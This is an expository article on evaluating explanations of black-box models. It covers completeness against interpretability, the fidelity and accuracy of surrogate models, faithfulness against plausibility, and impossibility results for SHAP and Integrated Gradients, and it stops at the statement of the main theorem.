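# Judging explanations of black-box models: agreement with the model or success on a task

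## The two ways to judge whether an explanation is complete

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by hand. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, and courts in the United States use one called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many of these models are black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. Size alone can make a model too complicated. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), an MIT survey, reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture.

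An explainer is a method that produces a readable account of a black-box model, such as a few rules, a small decision tree, a heat map over a picture or a paragraph of text. Most explainers work after training (post hoc) and leave the model unchanged. LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) is a typical example. It makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. LIME is local because it covers only the neighbourhood of one input, whereas a global explainer tries to cover the whole model. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) sorts explanations along these lines and distinguishes post hoc explanations from intrinsic ones, which come from models simple enough to read directly.

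The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* points out that explanations of real models can't be checked against a known correct answer. Researchers therefore use two indirect checks, and an explanation can pass either one and fail the other. The first measures how much of the model's behaviour the explanation reproduces. The second tests whether the explanation succeeds at a task, such as exposing a bias or helping someone make a decision.

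### Interpretability against completeness

Gilpin and colleagues supply the basic vocabulary. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the system in terms simple and meaningful enough for its user, which makes interpretability partly a fact about the user's knowledge and biases. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it becomes more complete as it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. ("Completeness" also names an axiom requiring feature attributions, the numbers an explainer gives to each input, to sum to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, and a score for circuits, small sub-networks that researchers isolate inside a larger one.)

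A computer program can always be explained completely by printing every parameter and operation. The printout for ResNet would be perfectly accurate, but no one could use it. At the other extreme, some descriptions are short and easy for anyone to follow but predict little. Gilpin and colleagues therefore ask researchers to judge an explainer along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness, instead of at one point. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, gives an example of moving along such a curve by fitting a decision tree 40 levels deep to the black box, then cutting away everything below level 10 so that a person can read it.

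Herman worried about who decides where to stop. She separates descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user. If researchers score explanations by asking people, persuasive ones will score better. Gilpin and colleagues build on this point, arguing that it is unethical to present a simplified description to raise trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

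For some years, it was unclear whether the trade-off could be proved or was only commonly observed. Gilpin's 2020 slides, which share the title *Explaining Explanations* with the survey, still listed a provable trade-off among the open questions. Rudin had already argued informally that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, making the black box unnecessary. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) derives bounds relating an explanation's error to its simplicity, and shows that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones while remaining accurate in the region they cover.

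Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot hold together: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that a fixed program can compute the system's output probabilities from the explanation to any precision, which is close to Gilpin and colleagues' perfect completeness. Let $Q(Y\mid X)$ be the probability the system gives to the right output $Y$ for input $X$, let $\ell$ be the encoded length of the explanation for that input, and let $C(Y\mid X)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $Y$ when given $X$ (its Kolmogorov complexity). Then, on average over the environment,

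$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y\mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell + 2\log(\ell+1)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y\mid X)] + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the system. The first term is small when the system performs well. The inequality makes sense if one thinks of data compression. Anyone holding the explanation can compute the system's probabilities, and can then single out the right output with a code of about $-\log Q$ symbols. Explanation and code together make a program that prints the output, and no such program can be shorter than the shortest one. So if the right-hand side is large and the system is good, the explanation has to be long.

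Suzuki and Wang conclude that explainers should aim at the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. This favours judging explanations by task, but the theorem doesn't show how to choose those parts. As they acknowledge, it also covers only complete faithfulness, so it doesn't establish how faithful a short explanation can be. In practice, no one can compute the complexity term for a real environment.

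### Four evaluations

Most of the work that Gilpin and colleagues surveyed used one of four evaluations.

The more direct way to judge an explanation is by its completeness to the model, meaning how closely it agrees with the black box. This suits surrogate models, which are simpler models fitted to imitate the black box, because their outputs can be compared with the black box's own. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls the measured agreement fidelity and treats the black box as the oracle. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth, so a surrogate that reproduces all of a bad model's outputs, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity.

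Many explanations make no predictions, so Gilpin and colleagues suggest judging their completeness on a substitute task. For example, a salience map cannot classify pictures, but it is meant to highlight the parts of a picture that influence the model's output. Researchers can measure that influence directly by covering each part in turn and recording how much the output changes. The map scores well if it correlates with those measurements.

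A third evaluation tests whether explanations distinguish biased models from unbiased ones. Researchers train some models to rely on a particular pattern and others to ignore it, then check whether the explanations show the difference. In the last, human evaluation, people rate how reasonable an explanation is, or use it to predict the model's behaviour or spot a bias.

The right evaluation depends on what the explanation describes. Gilpin and colleagues compare an explanation of a model's processing to a program's execution trace, and an explanation of its representations to a description of the program's data structures. Self-explaining systems are a separate case because their designers build the explanation into the architecture.

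| What the explanation covers | Typical methods | Suggested evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Processing: why this input leads to that output | Surrogate models, decision trees, extracted rules, salience maps | Completeness to the model; completeness on a substitute task |
| Representation: what information the network contains | Roles of layers, of single neurons, of directions in the network's internal space | Completeness on a substitute task; detecting biases |
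| Self-explaining systems | Attention, disentangled representations, generated text | Human evaluation; detecting biases |

A substitute task is a measurable stand-in that the researcher picks, and it need not be something the user wants done (the end task). For example, a hospital deciding whether to rely on a scan classifier has no direct use for a ranking of image patches by their effect on the output. The hospital may still benefit from the ranking, but that claim needs its own evidence. Explanations of representation raise a similar difficulty. Researchers often characterise a layer by feeding its output to a simple classifier for a new problem, such as telling bird species apart. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains information about birds, but the original network may not use that information for its own decisions.

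Detecting a bias is closer to an end task, since some users want to do exactly that, although the bias they worry about may be nothing like the one a researcher planted. Gilpin and colleagues warn that human evaluation of self-explaining systems can mislead. An unreasonable explanation may come from a fault in the system's decision process or in the part that writes the explanation, and a reasonable explanation can accompany a decision based on unreasonable rules.

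### Who takes part, and in what task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation has real users perform a real task. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives the example of software that marks fractures in X-rays. Radiologists would test the software and its explanations at work. A good baseline is how well one person's explanation helps another person do the same task.

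Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task, so that laypeople can stand in for scarce experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the assumption that shallower trees are easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate after someone has validated the assumption with people, though they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

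Nothing on Gilpin and colleagues' list specifically requires a test with the intended users doing their actual work, which is the most direct way to find out whether an explanation serves its end task. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, completeness to the model and completeness on a substitute task are usually functionally grounded, and human evaluation is mostly human-grounded. Application-grounded tests are expensive, which probably explains much of their absence. Doshi-Velez and Kim left as an open problem which stand-ins suit which real applications. They proposed building a large table, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, and looking for the factors that make methods succeed on similar tasks. Each cell would need its own experiment in a real application.

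### Faithfulness and plausibility

A user can also do well with a false explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They imagine a text classifier with a rigged explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when content words are highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though all the highlights misrepresent which words mattered to the classifier.

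So success on a task does not establish faithfulness. This is harmless for some purposes but harmful when the user needs the model's actual reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who takes an explanation of a risk score to be the model's reasoning, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. They would exclude human ratings of explanation quality from tests of faithfulness, because a person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model. On that view, Gilpin and colleagues' human evaluation contains two different measurements. Ratings of reasonableness measure plausibility, while asking people to predict the model's outputs measures something closer to completeness. Yang and colleagues separate the two as "persuasibility" and "fidelity", and add generalizability, meaning how well the knowledge in an explanation applies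 to new cases.

The distinction matters more now that language models write fluent explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. A wrong answer can also come with a faithful explanation, so readers can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether the answer is correct.

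Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the idea of anticipating behaviour into a measurement for these self-explanations. A language model answers a question, for example whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer a similar question that differs in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

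$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

A rise from 80% to 84% would score 0.2, since it is a fifth of the possible improvement. Across 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and other families, and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore carried information about behaviour, though most of the possible improvement was not achieved. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong forecast. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than steer a car into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to steer into the men when the sexes were swapped.

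This test measures completeness with respect to the model over a small region of inputs, using other language models in place of human readers. It catches an explanation that predicts badly but would pass one that predicts well for the wrong reasons. More generally, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that no one can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier called for faithfulness to be judged by degree, for particular models, tasks and regions of input, because they thought strict faithfulness would probably never be found.

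### A worked example: the lender

Suppose a lender's model decides on 1,000 applicants. It refuses all 40 who have some attribute B and approves those of the other 960 whose income is high enough. Three quarters of each group have a high enough income (30 of the 40 and 720 of the 960). An explainer produces the surrogate "approve if income is high enough".

| Applicants | Number | Model approves | Surrogate approves | Same decision |
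|---|---|---|---|---|
| With B | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Without B | 960 | 720 | 720 | 960 |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 750 | 970 |

The surrogate agrees with the model in 970 cases, a fidelity of 97%. An auditor who relies on the surrogate to learn whether B affects decisions will conclude that B is irrelevant. The surrogate approves 75% of each group, while the model approves none of the people with B.

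The statement "removing B changes 30 of 40 decisions" answers the auditor's question and gives the size of the effect, but it leaves out income, so we can't use it to predict the other 960 cases. The surrogate is therefore far more complete when judged by agreement with the model, but far less complete than the statement when judged on the auditor's task.

A slightly longer rule, "approve if income is high enough and B is absent", would satisfy both checks, because this black box is so simple. The checks conflict because the explanation's length is limited. An explainer that can use only one condition and maximizes agreement will choose income, since "refuse everyone with B and approve the rest" matches the model in only 760 cases. A condition that affects few people adds little to average agreement, so it is among the first things left out of a short surrogate. The auditor could also have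 found the problem by computing fidelity on the 40 applicants with B, where it falls to 25%, but would have had to suspect B first.

The error can run in the opposite direction. Rudin describes a surrogate for a recidivism model that includes the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. The surrogate may predict the model's outputs well even if the model never uses race, because race correlates with age and criminal history, which the model does use. Matching outputs therefore cannot show that the two models use the same features. Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw in the analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model that depended on race and then accused COMPAS of depending on it. Gilpin and colleagues cite the same analysis as a finding of racial bias. Rudin also objects that a surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the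 time. That seems the lesser problem, since anyone able to run the black box can see where the outputs differ.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested for the lender's problem in real data on income, bar examination results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They first proved that a surrogate's error in the gap between two groups' approval rates equals the difference between its average signed errors on the two groups. In the lender's case, the surrogate's error averages 0.75 on people with B and zero on everyone else, so a gap of 75 percentage points disappears. The differences they measured in real data were smaller, with fidelity for disadvantaged groups as much as 21% below the overall average across two types of black box and four explainers. Rebalancing or reweighting the groups while fitting the explanation narrowed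 the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them.

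## Measuring how closely a simpler model copies the black box

The lender's surrogate agreed with the model on 97% of all applicants, but on only 25% of those with attribute B. A fidelity score depends on how the researcher fitted the surrogate, which inputs they compared it on and how they counted disagreement, so a percentage reported without these details means little.

### Fitting and scoring a surrogate

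Fitting a surrogate is ordinary supervised learning, except that the researcher runs the black box on a set of inputs and trains a simple model to predict its outputs instead of the true answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that existing algorithms for finding the best small tree or rule list can fit surrogates using the black box's outputs as labels.

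The researcher then compares the two models, preferably on inputs held back from the fitting. Let $f_B$ be the black box, $f_W$ the surrogate (W for "white box") and $h$ the function that gives the true answer. Let $\ell$ be a loss, which is zero when two outputs match and larger when they don't. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, writes the two scores as

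$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\big(f_W(x), f_B(x)\big), \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\ell\big(f_W(x), h(x)\big).$$

If the loss is 0 when the two outputs are the same class and 1 when they differ, each score is the share of inputs on which they match.

### Trees and rules from neural networks

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, traces the extraction of rules from neural networks back to 1988. Interest peaked in the 1990s, declined, and returned with the recent concern about interpretability. "Pedagogical" methods use only the network's outputs, while "decompositional" methods use its weights to build rules neuron by neuron.

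Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced in the mid-1990s, uses only outputs. Algorithms that grow decision trees usually run short of data near the bottom, because every split divides the remaining examples. Trepan avoids this by making up new inputs that satisfy the conditions leading to a node and asking the network to label them, until it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing the split. It decides which node to split next by computing

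$$\text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

the share of inputs that arrive at node $n$ times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 5% disagreement, scores 0.02. A node that 1% of inputs reach, with total disagreement, scores 0.01 and has to wait. Craven and Shavlik stopped their trees at 15 internal nodes, so a small group could wait forever. This is how the lender's attribute B goes missing.

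Across four datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data. On heart disease, for example, the network was right in 84.5% of cases, Trepan's tree in 81.8% and the C4.5 tree in 71.0%.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) derives rules from the network's weights instead. It relies on ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input feature has a fixed set of possible values, an algorithm can list the combinations that switch a neuron on, note the weighted sum that applies, and carry the list forward to the next layer. In the paper's toy network, which uses a tomato's colour and size to predict whether it is ripe, the two hidden neurons reduce to the rule "ripe if red and either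 medium or big".

The full rule list matches the network on every possible input. This is stronger than 100% fidelity on a test set, which only shows agreement on the inputs tested. But the list is long. For a tiny network with nine hidden neurons, trained to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, it has 12,802 rules. Memorising every distinct positive example in the training data would take 1,793 rules. When Lal and Mithal kept only the rules that apply to at least one training example, 553 remained, with a fidelity of 99.2%.

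### Local surrogates

LIME, described earlier, fits its linear model $g$ to altered copies $z$ of an input $x$ by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f_B(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, so close copies count most. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the number of features that $g$ uses, which keeps the explanation sparse. (Other feature attributions, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, start from axioms about how to divide the credit for an output.)

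The user has to decide how fast the weight shrinks with distance, and this choice can change the explanation. Suppose a model approves anyone with an income above 30,000, and an applicant earns 60,000. If all the copies have incomes within 10,000 of the applicant's, the model approves every one of them. The surrogate "always approve" has perfect fidelity, and its coefficient for income is zero. If the copies range over 40,000 in each direction, the model refuses some of them, and the coefficient for income becomes positive. Fidelity is now lower, because a straight line cannot reproduce a step, but the applicant learns that the decision depended on income.

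### What goes into a fidelity figure

There is no standard neighbourhood for scoring local surrogates. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) generates 50,000 artificial inputs within a set radius and measures the typical gap between the surrogate's and the black box's predicted probabilities. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, cites some researchers who use real neighbours of the input and others who use artificial ones. It also describes computing fidelity separately for each class when one class is rare.

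The measured agreement also depends on the choice of loss. Suppose the black box gives an applicant a 51% chance of repaying, the surrogate gives 49%, and the cut-off is 50%. The predicted classes differ, but the squared difference between the probabilities is only 0.0004. If the black box gives 99% and the surrogate 51%, the classes agree, but the squared difference is 0.23. The direction of the scale also varies. *ExplainReduce* (2025) calls the average loss fidelity, so lower is better.

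The simpler model's complexity is usually the easiest thing to adjust. In *ReasonX* (2026), a tree three levels deep agreed with a boosted-tree model on 92.1% of held-out cases, and deeper trees would have agreed more often but produced longer rules. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the general aim as minimising the mismatch on a stated "use set" plus a penalty for complexity. It recommends that anyone using local surrogates report how they defined the neighbourhood and what fraction of test cases had an acceptable local fit. Fidelity figures are hard to compare without this information.

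Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows how much the inputs can matter for a single surrogate. He trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate $g$ to the network $f$. His fidelity score is the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

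The score was about 0.65 on the middle incomes and on the top tenth, but 0.289 on the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is much less linear among poor households. That may be right, but the score could also be lower because predicted prices vary less in poor areas. The formula divides by the variance of the network's outputs, so a smaller variance lowers the score even when the typical error doesn't grow. Measured against true prices, the surrogate's error was slightly smaller in the bottom tenth than in the middle.

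### Fidelity against accuracy

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four criteria for extracted rules in 1995, and these became the usual framework: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Fidelity and accuracy are defined above. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training runs produce the same classifications. They are comprehensible if there are few of them and each has few conditions.

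Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, objected that the first two criteria, fidelity and accuracy, conflict. When the network gets an input wrong, the rules must either copy its answer and lose accuracy or give the right answer and lose fidelity. He and his colleagues had built an algorithm that could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, and the framework gave them no basis for choosing.

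Suppose a black box makes a yes-or-no decision in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong.

| Surrogate | Agrees on the 900 correct cases | Agrees on the 100 errors | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly accurate | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Perfectly faithful | 900 | 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Halfway | 900 | 50 | 95% | 95% |
| Imperfect | 800 | 50 | 85% | 85% |

Zhou's solution is to choose the measure according to what the surrogate is for. Some people want an accurate model that they can read, and use the network only as a step towards it. They should drop fidelity, since copying the network's mistakes does them no good. Others will keep using the network and want to understand it. They should drop accuracy, because a surrogate that outperforms the network hides the network's faults. Zhou thinks the first goal is the main one in rule extraction. Bewley agrees that there is "no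 coherent halfway point", and the third row of the table shows why. That surrogate corrects 50 of the black box's errors and repeats the other 50, so someone replacing the black box would accept 50 avoidable mistakes, while someone studying it would miss 50 real ones.

However, this conflict arises only in cases that the black box gets wrong, because only there can a surrogate be right without agreeing with it, or agree without being right. Fidelity and accuracy, computed on the same inputs, therefore differ by at most the black box's error rate. Most surrogates are short enough to get many cases wrong that the black box gets right, and correcting these, which moves them from the fourth row to the third, improves both scores. If the black box is 99% accurate, the average scores barely distinguish Zhou's two goals, though the cases it gets wrong still do.

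Eshbaugh's results include a case where the two scores come apart. On medical insurance costs, his linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to a network that explained 0.87 of the variation in true costs. The surrogate explained only 0.67, while a linear model trained directly on the data explained 0.78. He takes this as evidence that a faithful surrogate can miss whatever made the network worth having. I think the sentence "can miss" is right, but the

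 gap between 0.67 and 0.78 probably has more to do with this particular network. If a network's errors are uncorrelated with its inputs, the best linear copy of the network is also the best linear fit to the data, and the two should score the same. The shortfall therefore points to a systematic error in the network, or to some difference in how the two linear models were fitted.

### Agents

When the black box is an agent, there is no longer a limit on how far the two scores can differ. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends on that action. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. There is usually no list of correct actions, so Bewley replaces accuracy with expected value, the average total reward the surrogate collects when it chooses the actions.

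Fidelity also becomes ambiguous because it depends on which states are used to compare the two policies. They could be the states that the black box visits, the states that the surrogate visits, or states that matter for a particular question. The two policies visit different states because one different action leads to a different next state, and the differences then grow. Suppose a surrogate has a 0.1% chance of picking a different action at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 1,000 steps, it has a 63% chance of departing from the black box at least once, and after that it may reach states that its training data never covered.

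Bewley found this confusion in several published studies, including his own. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) fitted decision trees to the actions of an agent that plays a Mario game, using the states the agent visited, and then let the trees play. As the trees grew, their reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's, and increasing the depth from six to seven doubled the tree's size without any gain. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, fitted trees to simulated drivers in the same way and counted crashes. The largest trees matched the drivers' actions in over 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

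A surrogate that chose the same actions as the black box in every state it reached would earn the same reward, so a 30% shortfall proves that the two differ somewhere. Bewley therefore goes a little too far in concluding that nobody should judge a surrogate built for explanation by letting it act. But equal rewards don't show that the two behave alike, since very different policies can earn the same amount. The differences behind a shortfall may also lie in states that the black box never reaches, where they are irrelevant to explaining its normal behaviour.

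Bastani and colleagues (2018) trained a decision tree on the states that the tree itself visited, which improved the tree's reward. They then used the tree to prove that the black box was stable and robust. Bewley doubts that the proof holds for the black box, which may spend its time in other states.

### Does the "no compromise" rule hold?

Zhou's rule is sound advice about what to optimise but weaker advice about what to measure. People who want to understand a model often want to understand its mistakes, and they need the true answers to find them. Lal and Mithal computed fidelity separately on the test cases that their networks got wrong. They compared their shortened rule lists with trees from a simplified version of Trepan that made no extra queries.

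| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Tree: fidelity on all cases | Tree: fidelity on errors | Short rule list: fidelity on all cases | Short rule list: fidelity on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 85.4% | 94.9% | 85.5% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 64.7% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 98.8% | 98.4% | 87.5% | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 96.2% | 95.1% | 38.5% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

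The published percentages for cars are consistent with a test set of 346 cases with 13 network errors. If so, the tree repeated five of those errors, corrected eight and made nine new ones. It was therefore almost exactly as accurate as the network and looked like a good copy, but it was a poor guide to where the network fails. The samples are small (the nursery figures are consistent with 32 errors), so the ranking of the methods is unreliable. The general drop is easier to believe, because a surrogate fitted to typical cases is unlikely to reproduce unusual mistakes.

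Accuracy can also serve as a check on fidelity. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether simple rules describe large pretrained models that make predictions from tables. A rule must track the model's probabilities, agree with it case by case beyond chance, and keep matching it after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule names. Its accuracy must also be within three percentage points of the model's, so a rule that did much better than the model would fail. This last condition differs from the compromise that Zhou rejected because it requires similar accuracy rather than high accuracy.

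Hybrid models come closer to a real middle way because they replace only part of the black box. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes systems in which a short rule list decides the cases it can handle and the black box decides the rest. Their designers trade accuracy against complexity and against the share of cases the rules cover. Zhou's question still has a definite answer for each case, because the rules need to be accurate where they decide, and any explanation of the remaining black box needs to be faithful.

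Making a model more readable often hurts its performance less than people assume. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) turned expert networks into small programs and found that more interpretable policies did not always perform worse, and sometimes performed better. No type of program gave the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task. These results are encouraging for people who want to replace a black box, but they don't show that the programs explain the original networks.

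Many researchers still leave the purpose unclear. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, note that earlier work on extracting rules from collections of decision trees compared methods by predictive performance and neglected fidelity. They also distinguish external fidelity, meaning agreement on outputs, from internal fidelity, meaning agreement on how the models produce them. A common test of internal fidelity ranks the features by importance in each model and correlates the two rankings. External fidelity can be high without internal fidelity, as in Rudin's recidivism example. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based explainers missed some of the features that mattered as the number of features grew.

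### Same answers, different reasons

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap between language models. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of a closed model, so they often study an open one and hope that the findings apply to both. The open model is a surrogate in a looser sense, since nobody has fitted it to the closed one and it need not be simple.

In one study, researchers gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no" (its log-odds). They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds, and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the changes. Across all pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and the median attribution fidelity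 was 0.45. When open models stood in for closed ones, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40. Two models can therefore give similar answers while relying on different sentences.

Part of the agreement on answers comes from both models being right. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, even if they have nothing else in common. Chlenski and colleagues found that prediction fidelity between Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 on questions whose true answer was yes and 0.35 on those whose true answer was no. The gap between the two kinds of fidelity narrowed once they took the true answer into account, and it reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. High overall fidelity between two accurate models is therefore weak evidence that one can explain the other.

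The open models' average attention patterns across the text were very similar, with a median squared correlation of 0.90. But one model's attention barely predicted how another's answer would change when a sentence was deleted (a median of 0.005). The closed models in the study were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the GPT-5 and Claude families because the providers do not release the probabilities that the test needs.

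## What mathematical proofs show about feature attributions and tasks

Unlike surrogates, feature attributions make no predictions that researchers could compare with the black box's. Researchers therefore justify SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, largely by their axioms, properties that any sensible attribution should have. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with two of these properties can do no better than guessing on some simple questions about a model.

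### Completeness and linearity

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain and $\mu$ the baseline, a distribution of inputs to compare $x$ with. The baseline might be the training data or a single neutral input, such as a black picture. If $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, the completeness axiom requires

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

If a model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying a loan and gives the baseline applicants 50% on average, the attributions must sum to 20 percentage points. This requirement is much weaker than describing the model completely, because it constrains only one sum and does not determine how the model behaves on any other input.

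The linearity axiom concerns models that are sums of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. A linear method gives feature $j$ the same number that it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Together, the axioms leave no freedom for such models:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f_j(X_j)].$$

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Start with a random input from the baseline and switch its features to their values in $x$ one at a time, in random order. The SHAP value of feature $j$ is the average change in the output at the moment when feature $j$ switches. In any one order, the changes add up to the difference between the final output and the starting output, so the averages satisfy completeness. In a sum of separate functions, switching feature $j$ changes only $f_j$, whatever the order, so SHAP also satisfies linearity.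 (This is the version that most software implements. Another version draws the remaining features from their distribution given the features already switched, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for it but did not prove them.)

Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline input $X$ to $x$ in a straight line and adds up the slopes along the way:

$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[(x_j - X_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(X + \alpha(x-X)\big)\,d\alpha\right].$$

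Summing over the features gives the total change in $f$ along the line, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method is therefore complete if $f is smooth enough along these lines. It is linear because, when $f$ is a sum of separate functions $f_j$, one for each feature, its slope with respect to feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of $f$ with respect to each feature at $x$. It uses no baseline and does not satisfy completeness.

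### The user's question as a hypothesis test

People often use attributions to work out what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Two common tasks require this kind of inference. In algorithmic recourse, a person wants to know how to change a feature, such as their credit score, to get a better decision. In spurious-feature detection, an investigator wants to know whether the output depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

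Bilodeau and colleagues treat such a question as a statistical test. Let $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ be the models with one behaviour near $x$, such as an output that rises with the feature, and let $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ be the models with a contrasting behaviour, such as an output that falls. The user sees only the attribution $\Phi(f)$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. The rule's quality depends on two numbers:

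$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}^{(0)}}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both are defined as an infimum, so each is the worst case over all the models in the set. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Such guessing always gives a sum of one, so a useful rule needs a larger sum.

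The main theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and every rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

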